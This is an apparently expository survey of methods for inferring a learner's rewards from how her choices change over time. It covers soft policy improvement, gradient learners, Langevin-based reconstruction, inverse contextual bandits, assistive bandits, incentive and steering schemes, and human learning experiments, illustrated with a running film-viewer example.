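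Suppose the viewer with two evenings left on her subscription has β = 10 and γ = 1, and begins by choosing at random. After one soft improvement, she starts the series tonight 73 percent of the time. Tomorrow she would watch the second episode 98 percent of the time if she had started the series, and would otherwise choose a film over the first episode 88 percent of the time. From these probabilities, the formula gives the first episode a reward 0.19 higher than a film's tonight, although its true reward is 0.2 lower. The shaping has moved some of the second episode's value from tomorrow to tonight. Over both evenings, the inferred rewards still correctly put the series exactly 0.2 ahead of two films.

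The predictor needs two consecutive policies in full, the transition rule and the discount factor. A wrong β only rescales the recovered reward, because β multiplies the whole right-hand side. If the reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the predictor can also remove the shaping and recover the reward up to a constant. But the theorem assumes the predictor knows the policies exactly. Jacq and colleagues give no error bound for policies estimated from finite data, and the logarithm greatly magnifies small errors in the estimated probabilities of rare choices, as it did for the averaging strategy.

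### Steps that don't fit

In a stateless problem, a soft improvement takes the learner to her final Boltzmann policy, whatever she was doing before. The formula fails badly for someone who gets there gradually. Suppose two actions differ in reward by 1 and β = 2, so a full improvement would make her choose the better action 88 percent of the time. If she starts at 50 percent and covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, she moves to 53.8 percent and then to 57.2 percent. The formula infers a gap of 0.08 from the first step and 0.15 from the second, when the true gap is 1. The disagreement between the two estimates is at least a warning that the formula doesn't fit, since shaping can't change the gap between two actions in the same state.

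Jacq and colleagues' practical algorithm searches for a single reward function that fits all the steps, with a separate shaping term for each step. It uses only a batch of states and actions from each successive policy. They tested it in a small grid world on four kinds of learner. The predictor received 1,000 state-action pairs per improvement and used a β of 1.4 instead of the 3.3 used in the simulation. They then trained a new agent on the inferred reward and scored it on the true one, where the best possible score was 5.68.

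| How the learner improved | Improvements seen | Learner's best score | New agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random mixtures | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The researchers conclude that the method's performance depends little on the learner's algorithm. The last row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because those learners mixed a uniform policy with the optimal one. Such a mixture already favours the best action in every state, so copying the most frequent action in each state would also have done well.

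In three simulated robot tasks, the new agent did much better than the learner, whose training the researchers had stopped early. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the new agent scored 1.54 on a reaching task, 1.40 on a running task and 1.53 with a four-legged robot, but −0.99 with a hopping robot. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper fell over so often early in training that the algorithm inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. Like the best-response distance, these scores measure whether the inferred reward leads to good behaviour, not whether the gaps are right.

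### Following the gradient

Ramponi and colleagues object that people and many algorithms sometimes get worse before they get better. They instead assume that the learner adjusts her policy's parameters in the direction that would raise her expected reward fastest. If the step is too large, it can lower her reward.

Their reward function is a weighted sum of q known features, with unknown weights ω. If θₜ stands for the d parameters of her policy at step t, the update is

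θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ Gₜ ω,

where ηₜ is the learning rate and Gₜ is a d × q table of how much each parameter affects the expected discounted total of each feature. The unknown weights enter linearly, so the predictor can find them by least squares. It chooses ω to minimise

Σₜ ‖(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) − ηₜ Gₜ ω‖²,

which has the solution

ω̂ = (Σₜ ηₜ² GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ × Σₜ ηₜ Gₜᵀ(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ).

The inverse exists only if no combination of features gives a zero gradient at every observed step. This condition rules out features that can express potential shaping, because such shaping adds the same discounted total to every policy and so has zero gradient.

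Suppose the viewer chooses only between thrillers, worth 0.9, and dramas, worth 0.5, and picks a thriller with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of her expected reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p) times the gap between the two values. If she starts from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, her first step raises θ by 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05. A predictor given this change and the learning rate can divide 0.05 by 0.5 × 0.25 to recover the gap of 0.4, even though she has barely begun to learn.

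The hard part is detecting the movement, which raises her share of thrillers only from 50 to 51.2 percent. To estimate the gap with a standard error of 20 percent, the predictor would need about 80,000 choices from each of the two policies. After twenty steps she picks thrillers 72 percent of the time, so about 300 choices from each of the first and last policies would be enough.

Ramponi and colleagues prove two finite-data bounds. In the first, the predictor knows the policy parameters and learning rates but estimates the gradients from n trajectories per policy, over m learning steps. With high probability, the error in the weights is at most of order

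(M/λ) × √(dq log(2/δ) / (2n)) × (√(log(dq)/m) + √(dq)).

M limits the size of the gradients, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and λ is smaller when the steps separate the features poorly. The error falls as 1/√n, but more learning steps shrink only the first term in the last bracket. With 100 parameters and five features, that term is 2.5 for a single step, while the second is 22 however many steps there are. The second term doesn't shrink because the noisy gradients are the explanatory variables in a regression. Noise in those variables doesn't average out as noise in the outcome would, and it typically pulls the estimated weights towards zero.

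The second bound covers a predictor that is given only trajectories and must also estimate the policies. Its error also falls like 1/√n, but the proof assumes a single step, a learning rate of 1 and normally distributed actions. The paper's full algorithm, LOGEL, also estimates unknown learning rates by alternating between them and the weights, and neither bound covers this. When the learning rates are unknown, the scale of the weights cannot be recovered, because doubling the weights and halving every learning rate leaves all the steps unchanged.

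In a grid world with five kinds of terrain, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, the predictor recovered the weights from one learning step when it had enough trajectories. With only five trajectories of 20 moves from each policy, it needed several steps, and its error kept falling as the number of steps rose from two to ten. Ramponi and colleagues infer that the term that doesn't shrink has little effect in practice. But they rescaled the recovered and true weights to the same length before comparing them, which would hide any shrinkage that affected all the weights equally.

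LOGEL also found good rewards for learners that used Q-learning and soft improvements, whereas the method of Jacq and colleagues failed on a gradient learner. In the robot tasks, LOGEL succeeded with the hopper, where the older method had failed, and with the reaching arm, though the new agent trained more slowly there. The comparison is somewhat uneven in LOGEL's favour, because its hopper reward had just two features, the distance moved and the squared size of the action. LOGEL therefore had to find little more than one ratio, while the older method had to fit a neural network.

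### Learners that never hold still

Both methods assume that the learner keeps each policy long enough to produce a batch of trajectories, and that the predictor knows where one batch ends and the next begins. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) consider a gradient learner that changes after every trajectory. They fit one policy to each bundle of B consecutive trajectories, treat the differences between successive fitted policies as the learner's steps, and train a neural network to find rewards that would explain those steps. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of known features.

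The predictor must know the learning rate, which has to be small, and see every state and action. Larger bundles provide more data but mix policies that differ more. If no choice probability changes by more than ε between trajectories of length T, the expected squared error in the fitted policy is, with high probability, at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²,

where |Π| is the number of policies the predictor considers. This is a finite-data guarantee, but for the policy and not for the reward. The proof also treats the policies in a bundle as independent, which a learner's successive policies are not.

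The bound is also too loose to be useful in the paper's own experiment, where γ = 0.999 and B = 15 make the first term about 56,000 × ε. A squared error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.000018. With ε that small, no choice probability could change by more than 9 percentage points over the experiment's 5,000 trajectories, so the agent would hardly be learning.

In the experiment, the learner had to cross a 7 × 7 grid to a goal worth 20, over squares with penalties between 2 and 5. A new agent trained on the inferred reward scored 57.8, about the same as one trained on the true reward, which scored 57.5. The reward inferred from only the first 750 trajectories already had roughly the right shape. The inferred reward was least certain for squares the learner seldom visited. The learner's policy was a network with 16 hidden units, and the new agent's score fell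 to 46.9 when the predictor fitted a network with 32.

### Mapping the reward from noisy gradients

Another approach is to try to reconstruct the expected reward of every possible policy by observing many gradient learners, or one that keeps restarting from random points. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) describes a predictor that is given the learners' parameters θ at each step and the distribution of their starting points. Krishnamurthy calls the method passive because the predictor can't choose where the learners evaluate their gradients.

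The predictor moves a point of its own through the space of parameters. Each change in a learner's θ reveals a noisy gradient. If the learner is close to the predictor's point, the predictor pushes the point in the direction of that gradient, and if the learner is far away, it almost ignores the gradient. It also adds random noise at every step. Physicists use the same kind of motion, called *Langevin dynamics*, to describe a particle jostled by heat. In the long run, the point visits each region with a density proportional to

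exp(c × R(θ)),

where R(θ) is the expected reward of the policy with parameters θ, and c depends on the step sizes. If the density is 2.7 times as high around one policy as around another, c × R differs by about 1. The logarithm works here as it does for a Boltzmann learner, except that the predictor supplies the randomness. Since the predictor doesn't know the learners' step size, it can recover R only up to scale and a constant.

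*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) introduced the method with a guarantee that holds only in the limit. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, added one for finite data. After k steps of size ε, the distribution of the predictor's point is within

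O(kε√ε + exp(−kε))

of the target in *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. The second term falls as the point forgets where it started, and the first grows as discretisation errors build up. For a fixed step size, running longer therefore makes the bound worse after a while. Ignoring constants, a distance of 0.1 takes about 1,200 steps and a distance of 0.01 takes about a million.

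Snow and Krishnamurthy also prove that suitable settings can make the reconstructed function as accurate as desired, with high probability. Their proof requires that the learners' gradients stay noisy and do not shrink to zero while the predictor is observing. Learners that restart early enough can meet this requirement.

Of these methods, this one reconstructs the most and assumes the least about the form of the reward. But it requires access to the learner's parameters. For the film viewer, those would be the numbers inside her softmax, and the service sees only the films she watches. The method also slows down when there are many parameters, because a learner then rarely comes close to the predictor's point. Krishnamurthy addresses this by averaging over a large pool of gradients at each step, which also removes the need to know the starting distribution. With a constant step size, the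 predictor can keep tracking a reward that changes.

### Changing beliefs from a single record

A hospital or a streaming service usually has one long record of choices, but not the learner's policies or parameters. *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, by Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, tries to recover from such a record both what the learner believed at each point and the true weights of her reward. The predictor sees the options and the choice in each round but not the outcomes.

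One version assumes that the learner updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses through a softmax. The other assumes only that her beliefs drift smoothly, and it recovers the path of those beliefs but not the true weights. The paper proves no error bound for either version, with finite or unlimited data.

The researchers tested the method on simulated learners that each matched 500 donated livers to patients. The table gives the error in estimating the true weights, summed over eight features of the patient and the organ. Assigning every feature the same weight would produce an error of 0.48.

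| Simulated learner | Method that ignores learning | Inverted soft improvement | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the weights throughout | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Updates by Bayes' rule and samples from its beliefs | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Learns everything at once, halfway through | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Improves, then partly forgets | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These are averages of five runs, and results from the two older methods varied a great deal between runs. Inverting soft improvements helps little because patients arrive regardless of earlier decisions. According to the paper, this leaves no future consequences to work out, so the model can only treat learning as becoming less random. Another method did far worse, with errors above 1.4. It assumes that later choices earn more reward than earlier ones, but sicker patients may arrive later, and their results can be poor however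 much the decisions have improved.

Hüyük and colleagues then applied the smooth-drift version to real liver transplants in the United States. They sampled 2,500 donations from a national registry and compared each recipient with two other patients on the waiting list at the time. In 2000, creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) and INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) were the least important features. Both became much more important over the following years. MELD, a scoring system that relies heavily on them, came into use in 2002. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, when more patients were receiving exceptions to the score, and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The algorithm had no information about the introduction of MELD, the increase in exceptions or the cap.

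The match with known events suggests that the method can detect real changes in behaviour. It is weaker evidence about beliefs or preferences, because clinicians who comply with a new scoring rule would make the same choices as clinicians who have learned that kidney function matters. The analysis didn't use patients' survival as feedback because the researchers would have had to assume how each outcome changed the clinicians' beliefs. They accept that the method describes how people effectively behave and doesn't identify their real intentions.

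They also warn against running the method first and looking for explanations afterwards. Bilirubin, the third component of MELD, gained importance only in 2008, six years after the score was introduced. The paper suggests that bilirubin's smaller weight in the score mattered less until patients became sicker, which is plausible but is the kind of after-the-fact explanation they warn against.

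## What changes when the observer can also act?

An observer that can act affects what the learner finds out. If the film service plays a comedy the viewer didn't ask for, she learns something about comedies, and her later choices reveal some of it to the service. If the service overrules her choices, it can also stop her from learning what she likes.

### A robot that can overrule her

The assistive multi-armed bandit, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a simple model of this situation. A person faces several actions with fixed but unknown average rewards. Each round goes as follows.

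1. She suggests an action, based on the actions taken so far and the rewards she received.
2. A robot sees her suggestion and takes either that action or another one.
3. She sees which action the robot took and receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

The robot's aim is to keep her regret low. This is easy if she already knows what she wants and merely makes random slips. Suppose she suggests action i with a fixed probability fᵢ and suggests the best action more often than any other, with probability f*. The robot takes whichever action she has suggested most often so far. Proposition 1 states that the total expected regret is then at most

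Σᵢ gap(i) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²,

summed over the worse actions, however many rounds they play. Say the viewer's gaps are 0.2 for comedies, 0.4 for dramas and 0.8 for documentaries, and she asks for thrillers 70 percent of the time and each other genre 10 percent of the time. The bound comes to about 5.2. If the service simply followed her requests, she would lose 140 over 1,000 evenings.

No robot can do this well for every learner who starts out ignorant. Even someone who sees all the rewards must have regret that grows at least as fast as log T in some bandit problems, and the robot sees less.

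### Exploring on her behalf

The robot that works well for a person who already knows her preferences can fail one who is still learning them. Proposition 4 concerns a greedy learner, who always suggests the action with the best average so far. She has two actions and already knows what one of them is worth. If the other starts badly, she suggests the familiar one, the robot takes it, and the other is never tried again. This happens with positive probability, so her expected average regret doesn't vanish.

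A greedy learner can get stuck without a robot, so the proposition shows only that the robot fails to get her unstuck. But the robot can also do harm, as an example (not from the paper) shows. Suppose comedies always give the viewer 0.5, while a thriller gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. She starts with a thriller, then suggests the genre with the better average 95 percent of the time and the other genre 5 percent of the time. On her own, she would eventually discover that thrillers are better and then lose only 0.01 per evening on average.

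With the robot, the first thriller has a 30 percent chance of disappointing her. She then asks mostly for comedies, and the robot treats her occasional requests for a thriller as slips and overrules them. If it breaks ties in favour of her latest request, there is at least a 25 percent chance that she never sees another thriller. In that case she loses 0.2 per evening forever, twenty times what she would have lost alone.

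The robot can solve this by exploring for her. It reserves some rounds, less and less often, for trying each action, and otherwise takes the action she has suggested most often. If it reserved rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, exploration would take up only 100 of the first 10,000 rounds, but it would never stop, so her average for every action would converge to its true value. Under Proposition 2, average regret then goes to zero, provided she suggests the action with the best average more often than any other. The greedy learner and the experimenting viewer both meet this condition. The proposition gives no rate for the fall in regret.

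### A poor learner who is easy to help

Suppose a film is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and that thrillers, comedies, dramas and documentaries succeed 90, 70, 50 and 10 percent of the time. A *win-stay-lose-shift* learner asks for the same genre again after a success and a random other genre after a failure. She never settles on one genre, because even thrillers fail one time in ten. In the long run she watches thrillers 61 percent of the time and averages 0.14 less per evening than if she always chose them, so she is not a no-regret learner.

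Yet Chan and colleagues prove that she and a robot can together match the lowest regret possible for someone who sees the rewards directly (Proposition 5). She asks for the genre the robot has just played if the film was a success, and for a different one if it was a failure. The robot can therefore infer every reward and run any bandit algorithm, using her requests only as reports of how the last film went.

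A predictor that could only observe this learner would also do well if it were given her rule. After a comedy, she asks for another comedy 70 percent of the time, which equals the average reward of comedies. She would watch about 203 comedies in 1,000 evenings, enough for the predictor to estimate that average with a standard error of 0.03. Unlike the other learners in this literature, she reveals the reward and not just the gap between rewards, because she compares each film with a fixed standard instead of with other films.

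She needn't even be trying to choose well. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who suggested one action after every success and another after every failure would be just as easy to help. What matters is how much her suggestions reveal. Proposition 6 measures this with *mutual information*, the number of bits by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose each of N actions is equally likely to be the best. If the robot picks a wrong action in round t with probability at most f(t), her suggestions up to then must contain at least

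(1 − f(t)) × log₂ N − 1

bits about which action is best. Singling out one of four actions takes 2 bits, so a robot that is right 90 percent of the time needs at least 0.8 bits from her. The bound is loose because the proof allows a full bit for uncertainty about whether the robot is wrong. A sharper version of the same inequality would require 1.37 bits. With only two actions, the printed bound is never above zero and so has no force.

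A person's suggestions can't contain more information about the best action than she has received, so the robot has to let her try each action often enough to learn about it. If the robot always took the action that currently looked best, she would stop learning about the others, and the robot could no longer learn about them from her.

### Four actions and fifty rounds

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people with four actions, rewards of 0 or 1, and 50 rounds. Besides win-stay-lose-shift, they used four learners:

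- an ε-greedy learner, who usually suggests the action with the best average and otherwise suggests one at random;
- a Thompson sampler;
- an upper-credible-limit (UCL) learner, who favours uncertain actions and adds softmax noise, a rule that other researchers have proposed as a model of people;
- a Gittins index learner, who follows the best possible strategy for an endless version of the problem in which later rewards count for less.

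In one test, the observer only watched. After five choices, it estimated the four average rewards twice, once with the correct model of the learner and once assuming that the learner already knew her rewards and made random mistakes. The table gives the log probability density that the observer assigned to the true rewards. This value was 0 before the observer saw any choices.

| Learner | Correct model | Assumed to know her rewards |
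|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| UCL | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

A value of 0.95 means that the density at the true rewards rose by a factor of 2.6. For three of the five learners, an observer that ignored their learning had worse estimates than if it hadn't watched at all. Even with the correct model, five choices by the Thompson sampler or the UCL learner, which both choose with a lot of randomness, barely improved the observer's estimates.

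The researchers then trained a neural network to act as a robot assistant for each type of learner. The win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5 with help, compared with 3.2 for the best learner without help. To test robots on people they weren't trained to assist, the researchers paired every robot with every type of person, including one who knew her rewards. The next table shows how much each pairing increased reward over 50 rounds compared with no assistance, with a row for each robot and a column for each type of person.

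| Robot trained for | ε-greedy person | Win-stay-lose-shift person | Thompson person | UCL person | Gittins person | Person who knows her rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
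| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
| Someone who knows her rewards | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

Robots that assumed the learner knew her rewards made four of the five learners worse off. A wrong model of learning could also do harm, because the ε-greedy learner benefited only from the robot trained for her. That robot helped all four of the weaker learners, but the one trained for the Gittins learner helped only the UCL learner. The Gittins learner lost 0.71 even with the robot trained for her. A robot that simply obeyed her would have lost nothing, so the training evidently didn't find the best strategy.

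Chan and colleagues also compared twelve learners, including more and less random versions of the ε-greedy and Thompson rules. Learners whose first five suggestions contained more information about the best action tended to have lower regret when assisted (correlation −0.82). Most of the twelve are variants of just two rules, so this is weaker evidence of a general law than the same correlation across twelve unrelated rules would be.

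In another version, the robot chose in each round whether to act or let the person act. The trained robots first tried the actions on her behalf, then watched what she chose, and finally took the action she seemed to prefer. A robot trained for someone who already knew her rewards skipped the first stage.

The most important of these results is the danger of mistaking an agent that is still learning for one whose preferences are settled. The others are hard to apply, because the setting has no states, no human subjects and no features that connect one action to another. Training a network in simulation also leaves open how a designer should build a model of learning into an ordinary recommendation algorithm. Even a small experiment with people would have tested the idea better than some of the additional theorems did.

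### Random payments

An observer can change what the learner's options are worth instead of overruling her. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies a *principal* that pays an *agent* to choose what the principal prefers. Its main example is an electricity company that pays the operator of home batteries to reserve capacity for the grid. In each round, the principal offers a payment for every action, and the agent picks an action while still learning its own random rewards. The principal sees the choice and its own profit but not the agent's reward.

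Random payments reveal gaps between how much a viewer values two genres that observing her choices can't, much as changing prices do. If the service pays her 0.5 extra to watch a comedy, she accepts if she prefers thrillers by 0.2 and refuses if she prefers them by 0.8. A payment exposes a wrong estimate of the gap when it falls between the estimate and the true gap, and some payments will fall there if the service varies them at random.

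Because the agent makes mistakes while it learns, the principal can't insist that its estimate fit every choice. Dogan and colleagues look for the rewards s that minimise

Σₜ [maxₐ (s(a) + πₜ(a)) − (s(aₜ) + πₜ(aₜ))],

where πₜ(a) is the payment offered for action a in round t and aₜ is the agent's choice. This is the total amount the agent would have lost by its choices if s were correct. It resembles the minimum-regret method for auctions, but compares each choice with the best action in that round instead of with the best fixed action.

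Suppose the service makes the viewer six offers:

| Extra payment for a comedy | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her choice | thriller | thriller | comedy | thriller | comedy | comedy |

No gap fits all six choices, since she accepted 0.15 and refused 0.18. Any gap between 0.15 and 0.18 gives the smallest total loss, 0.03. If the true gap is 0.2, she made a mistake by accepting 0.15, but it moved the estimate only slightly.

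Proposition 4 of the paper shows that this method can tell the true rewards from false ones. It assumes that the principal draws payments uniformly from a range wide enough to reverse any preference, and that after an initial period the agent's chance of a mistake in round t is at most k√(ln(2t)/t), for some constant k. Take any candidate that is wrong by at least β about some reward, measured relative to a reference action. The probability that the agent's choice in round t counts against this candidate by at least o, where o is less than β, is at least

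α × (β − o)² × (1 − k√(ln(2t)/t)).

Every false candidate therefore keeps accumulating losses. The constant α can be tiny, because the payments for the other actions have to be low enough not to interfere. For the payment range in the paper's simulations, α includes a factor of 1/8 for each action beyond the second. With ten actions, these factors multiply to about one in 17 million.

The guarantee also improves slowly. In each round of random payments, a candidate that is wrong by β incurs a loss of order β with probability of order β², so it accumulates a loss of order β³ per round. But the agent's mistakes also cause the true rewards to accumulate a total loss of order √t. If the principal offers random payments in about t^(1/2+w) of the first t rounds, it can rule out only errors larger than about t^(−w/3). The method requires w to be below 1/4, so the guaranteed error shrinks at best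 like t^(−1/12), and halving it takes about 4,000 times as many rounds.

Over T rounds, this principal loses on the order of T^(11/12), ignoring logarithms, compared with one that knew everything from the start. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023), by the same researchers, gives a bound of order √(T log T) for an agent that already knows its rewards. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these are about 316,000 and 1,000. Some of the difference may come from the proof rather than from any real loss caused by the agent's learning. In simulations with five and ten actions, the estimates approached the true rewards over 40,000 rounds.

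*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) alternates between payments meant to probe the agents' preferences and payments based on the current estimates of those preferences. The estimates converge to the true preferences if the probing is varied enough.

An agent that knows it is being studied could mislead the principal. A viewer who would watch a documentary for an extra 0.8 might refuse anything below 1, so that the service learns to offer her more. The no-regret assumption limits this pretence, because each time she turns down an offer of 0.9 she adds 0.1 to her regret. Dogan and colleagues accept that the principal can't detect the pretence, and assume that the agent isn't trying to work out what the principal wants. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies the harder problem of an agent that plans ahead and has private information.

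### Searching for one gap at a time

Yorulmaz and Başar turn that limit into a search procedure. For each action, the principal looks for the gap, which is the smallest extra payment that would make that action the learner's best choice. The principal keeps an interval that must contain the gap, initially 0 to 1, and tests two payments, a quarter of the interval's width below and above its midpoint. One test might be inconclusive, because a payment very close to the gap makes the learner almost indifferent, so low regret hardly restricts what she does. The two payments are far enough apart that at least one test must be conclusive.

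If the agent's regret over N rounds is at most C√N, each test lasts 256C²/w² rounds, where w is the current width of the interval. The principal concludes that the payment is roughly enough if the agent takes the action in at least three quarters of the rounds, and roughly too little if she takes it in at most one quarter. Each pair of tests shortens the interval by at least a sixth.

Suppose the gap for documentaries is 0.8 and C is 1. The service first tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75, for 256 rounds each. At 0.25, each documentary she watches adds 0.55 to her regret. Her limit is √256 = 16, so she can watch at most 29, and the service concludes that 0.25 is too little. At 0.75, each documentary adds only 0.05, so she could watch one every evening without reaching the limit. In the worst case, these tests narrow the interval for the gap only to between 0.17 and 1. Estimating this one gap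 to within 0.025 could take about 570,000 choices.

The search works only if earlier payments don't influence the learner. The gradual payments used by Zhang and colleagues avoid this requirement when there is only one learner. With several players, both methods pay all but one of them to keep playing a particular action. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a payment of 2 for that action makes it better than any alternative by at least 1, so a no-regret player soon takes it almost every time. The principal can then study the remaining player against fixed opponents.

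Once the principal knows the gaps, it can use payments to *steer* the players towards an outcome it prefers. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that it can do this while still learning the game. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the outcome's shortfall from the principal's best equilibrium shrinks with the number of rounds T like T^(−1/4), and the average payment shrinks like T^(−1/8). If we also ignore constants, the average payment takes 100 million rounds to fall to 0.1.

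### Steering without money

An observer that can't pay a learner may still influence her by playing a game with her, in which each player's reward depends on both players' actions. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) calls this observer the optimizer. The optimizer aims for the *Stackelberg value*, the highest average reward it could get by committing to one fixed mix of actions while the learner responds as well as she can. Earlier work showed that, under mild conditions, an optimizer that knows the learner's rewards can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner.

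Without that knowledge, no strategy works in general. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar construct two games that differ only in the learner's rewards. For every optimizer strategy, some no-regret learner makes the optimizer fall short of the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T in one of the two games (Theorem 1). The optimizer could succeed in either game if it knew which one it was playing, so the obstacle is finding out the learner's rewards.

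Payments avoid this obstacle because they add a known amount to the learner's reward for a known action. When the optimizer changes its own action, it also changes the learner's rewards, but by amounts it doesn't know. So even when it can infer her rewards, it can't determine their unit, whereas a principal that pays can express every gap between them in money.

The optimizer can succeed if it knows something about how the learner updates her policy. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar first consider a learner with two actions who always shifts towards the one that would have done better in the last round. The optimizer varies its mix of actions until it finds the mix at which she changes direction. Their second learner uses *mirror ascent*, a family of gradient methods, with known step sizes. The optimizer plays each of its actions many times and infers her rewards from the changes in her policy, averaging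 out the noise. In both cases, if her regret is of order √T, suitable settings keep the optimizer's total shortfall to order T^(3/4), so its average shortfall per round tends to zero. However, both methods require the optimizer to see the probabilities with which she chooses, while a film service sees only the film she picked.

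## Do people learn in either way, and what does a wrong model cost?

Every guarantee so far depends on a definition of the learner that people may not fit. Psychologists can check this in experiments where they set the rewards, which lets them measure how much each participant loses.

### Regret over ninety choices

*Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) describes an experiment in which 326 people each made 90 choices in a bandit task. The researchers classified the participants by how their total regret grew: linearly for 59.2 percent, as a power of the number of choices for 19.3 percent, and logarithmically for 21.5 percent. The average exponent was about 0.9. If regret grows like t^0.9, average regret shrinks like t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many choices.

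*Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (2015) gives more detail on the same participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. With one arrangement of the rewards, 53 of 206 people performed well, but with another only 17 of 120 did. These 70 people make up 21.5 percent of the sample, so they are presumably the ones with logarithmic regret. They outperformed standard bandit algorithms, probably because they started with good expectations about the task.

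Most participants didn't look like no-regret learners, although 90 choices can't show what they would have done in the long run. Even the 2013 paper's algorithm, whose regret is provably logarithmic, can lose at a constant rate when there are more options than rounds. But setting the regret limit f(T) too low leads to false conclusions. Suppose someone spends 45 of her 90 choices on an option that is worse than her favourite by 0.4, for a total regret of 18. A limit of √90, or about 9.5, would imply that the gap is at most 9.5/45, or 0.21. A predictor that copied her last action would still lose about as much as she does, but that is 0.2 per round for as long as she keeps this up.

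The straight lines are only weak evidence for a fixed-β Boltzmann learner, who never stops making mistakes. Someone who settled on a mediocre option after ten tries would produce a straight line too. Regret also stayed high for the low-value bidders in the laboratory auctions, who kept bidding too much.

### Bonuses and changing noise

The averaging strategy recovers gaps if the learner's choices depend only on her reward estimates, those estimates converge to the truth, and β is constant and known. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that this model doesn't capture humans' bounded rationality, since a perfectly Boltzmann agent would have to estimate every reward perfectly.

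People depart from the Boltzmann formula in several ways. The 2013 paper cites earlier experiments in which people gave uncertain options a bonus, much as a UCB learner does. Psychologists call this *directed exploration*. Proposition 5 can still apply, because we can count the bonus as an error in the learner's estimate. If the bonus for an option she has tried n times is proportional to 1/√n, and she keeps trying every option, the bonuses add up to order √T, which the proposition allows.

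Changes in how randomly people choose are a bigger problem. In the same experiments, this randomness depended on the number of rounds in the task, so a β measured in a short task may give the wrong scale for the utility gaps in a long one.

People may be using this randomness to explore, as the 2013 paper suggests. If so, β should also rise during a session, because exploring is worth less as the end approaches. The paper's own model of human choice lets β grow roughly with the logarithm of the round number, so the averaging strategy would need adjusting.

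### Memory and habit

The assumption that people learn the value of their options may be wrong. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) analysed seven datasets covering 594 people. In six of the datasets, participants had to learn by trial and error which of three actions was correct for each item in a set of two to six.

Someone who learns values should become less likely to repeat an error the more often it has failed. People did avoid their past errors with small sets of items. With six items, they no longer did so in four of the five datasets that included this size. In two datasets, the errors people made late in learning were ones they had already made more often than the alternative error. Extra randomness can't explain this, because enough to produce the pattern would have made people much less accurate than they were.

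The model that fitted best combines a fast, limited working memory with a slower habit. The memory registers whether an action was right, while the habit strengthens whatever action the person took, even if it was wrong. The same combination also fitted best in a seventh dataset, with random feedback and 34 participants. The habit alone would perform at chance. But memory steers people towards good actions and habit then repeats them, so their behaviour can look as if they had learned values.

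A predictor that mistakes habit for value will get the gaps wrong. Here is a simple version (not Collins's model). Suppose that for two options

ln(odds of the better option) = β × gap + h × (its share of past choices − the other's share),

where h is the strength of the habit. With β = 2 and a gap of 0.5, someone with no habit takes the better option 73 percent of the time. With h = 1 she settles at 84 percent, and the averaging strategy infers a gap of 0.84 however long it watches. With h = 3 and two *equally* good options, whichever gets ahead early ends up with 93 percent of her choices, and the inferred gap is 1.29. Her choices do settle down, but not on the Boltzmann policy for her rewards, which is what Proposition 5 requires.

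Collins's participants were looking for a correct answer, which is different from finding out what they enjoy. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* uses a task closer to the film viewer's, in which people chose repeatedly among four options that gave between 1 and 100 points. The researchers used AI to find short programs that predict the choices. In a simplified version of these programs, the value of the chosen option is its latest reward, and the values of the other options drift towards an average of recent rewards.

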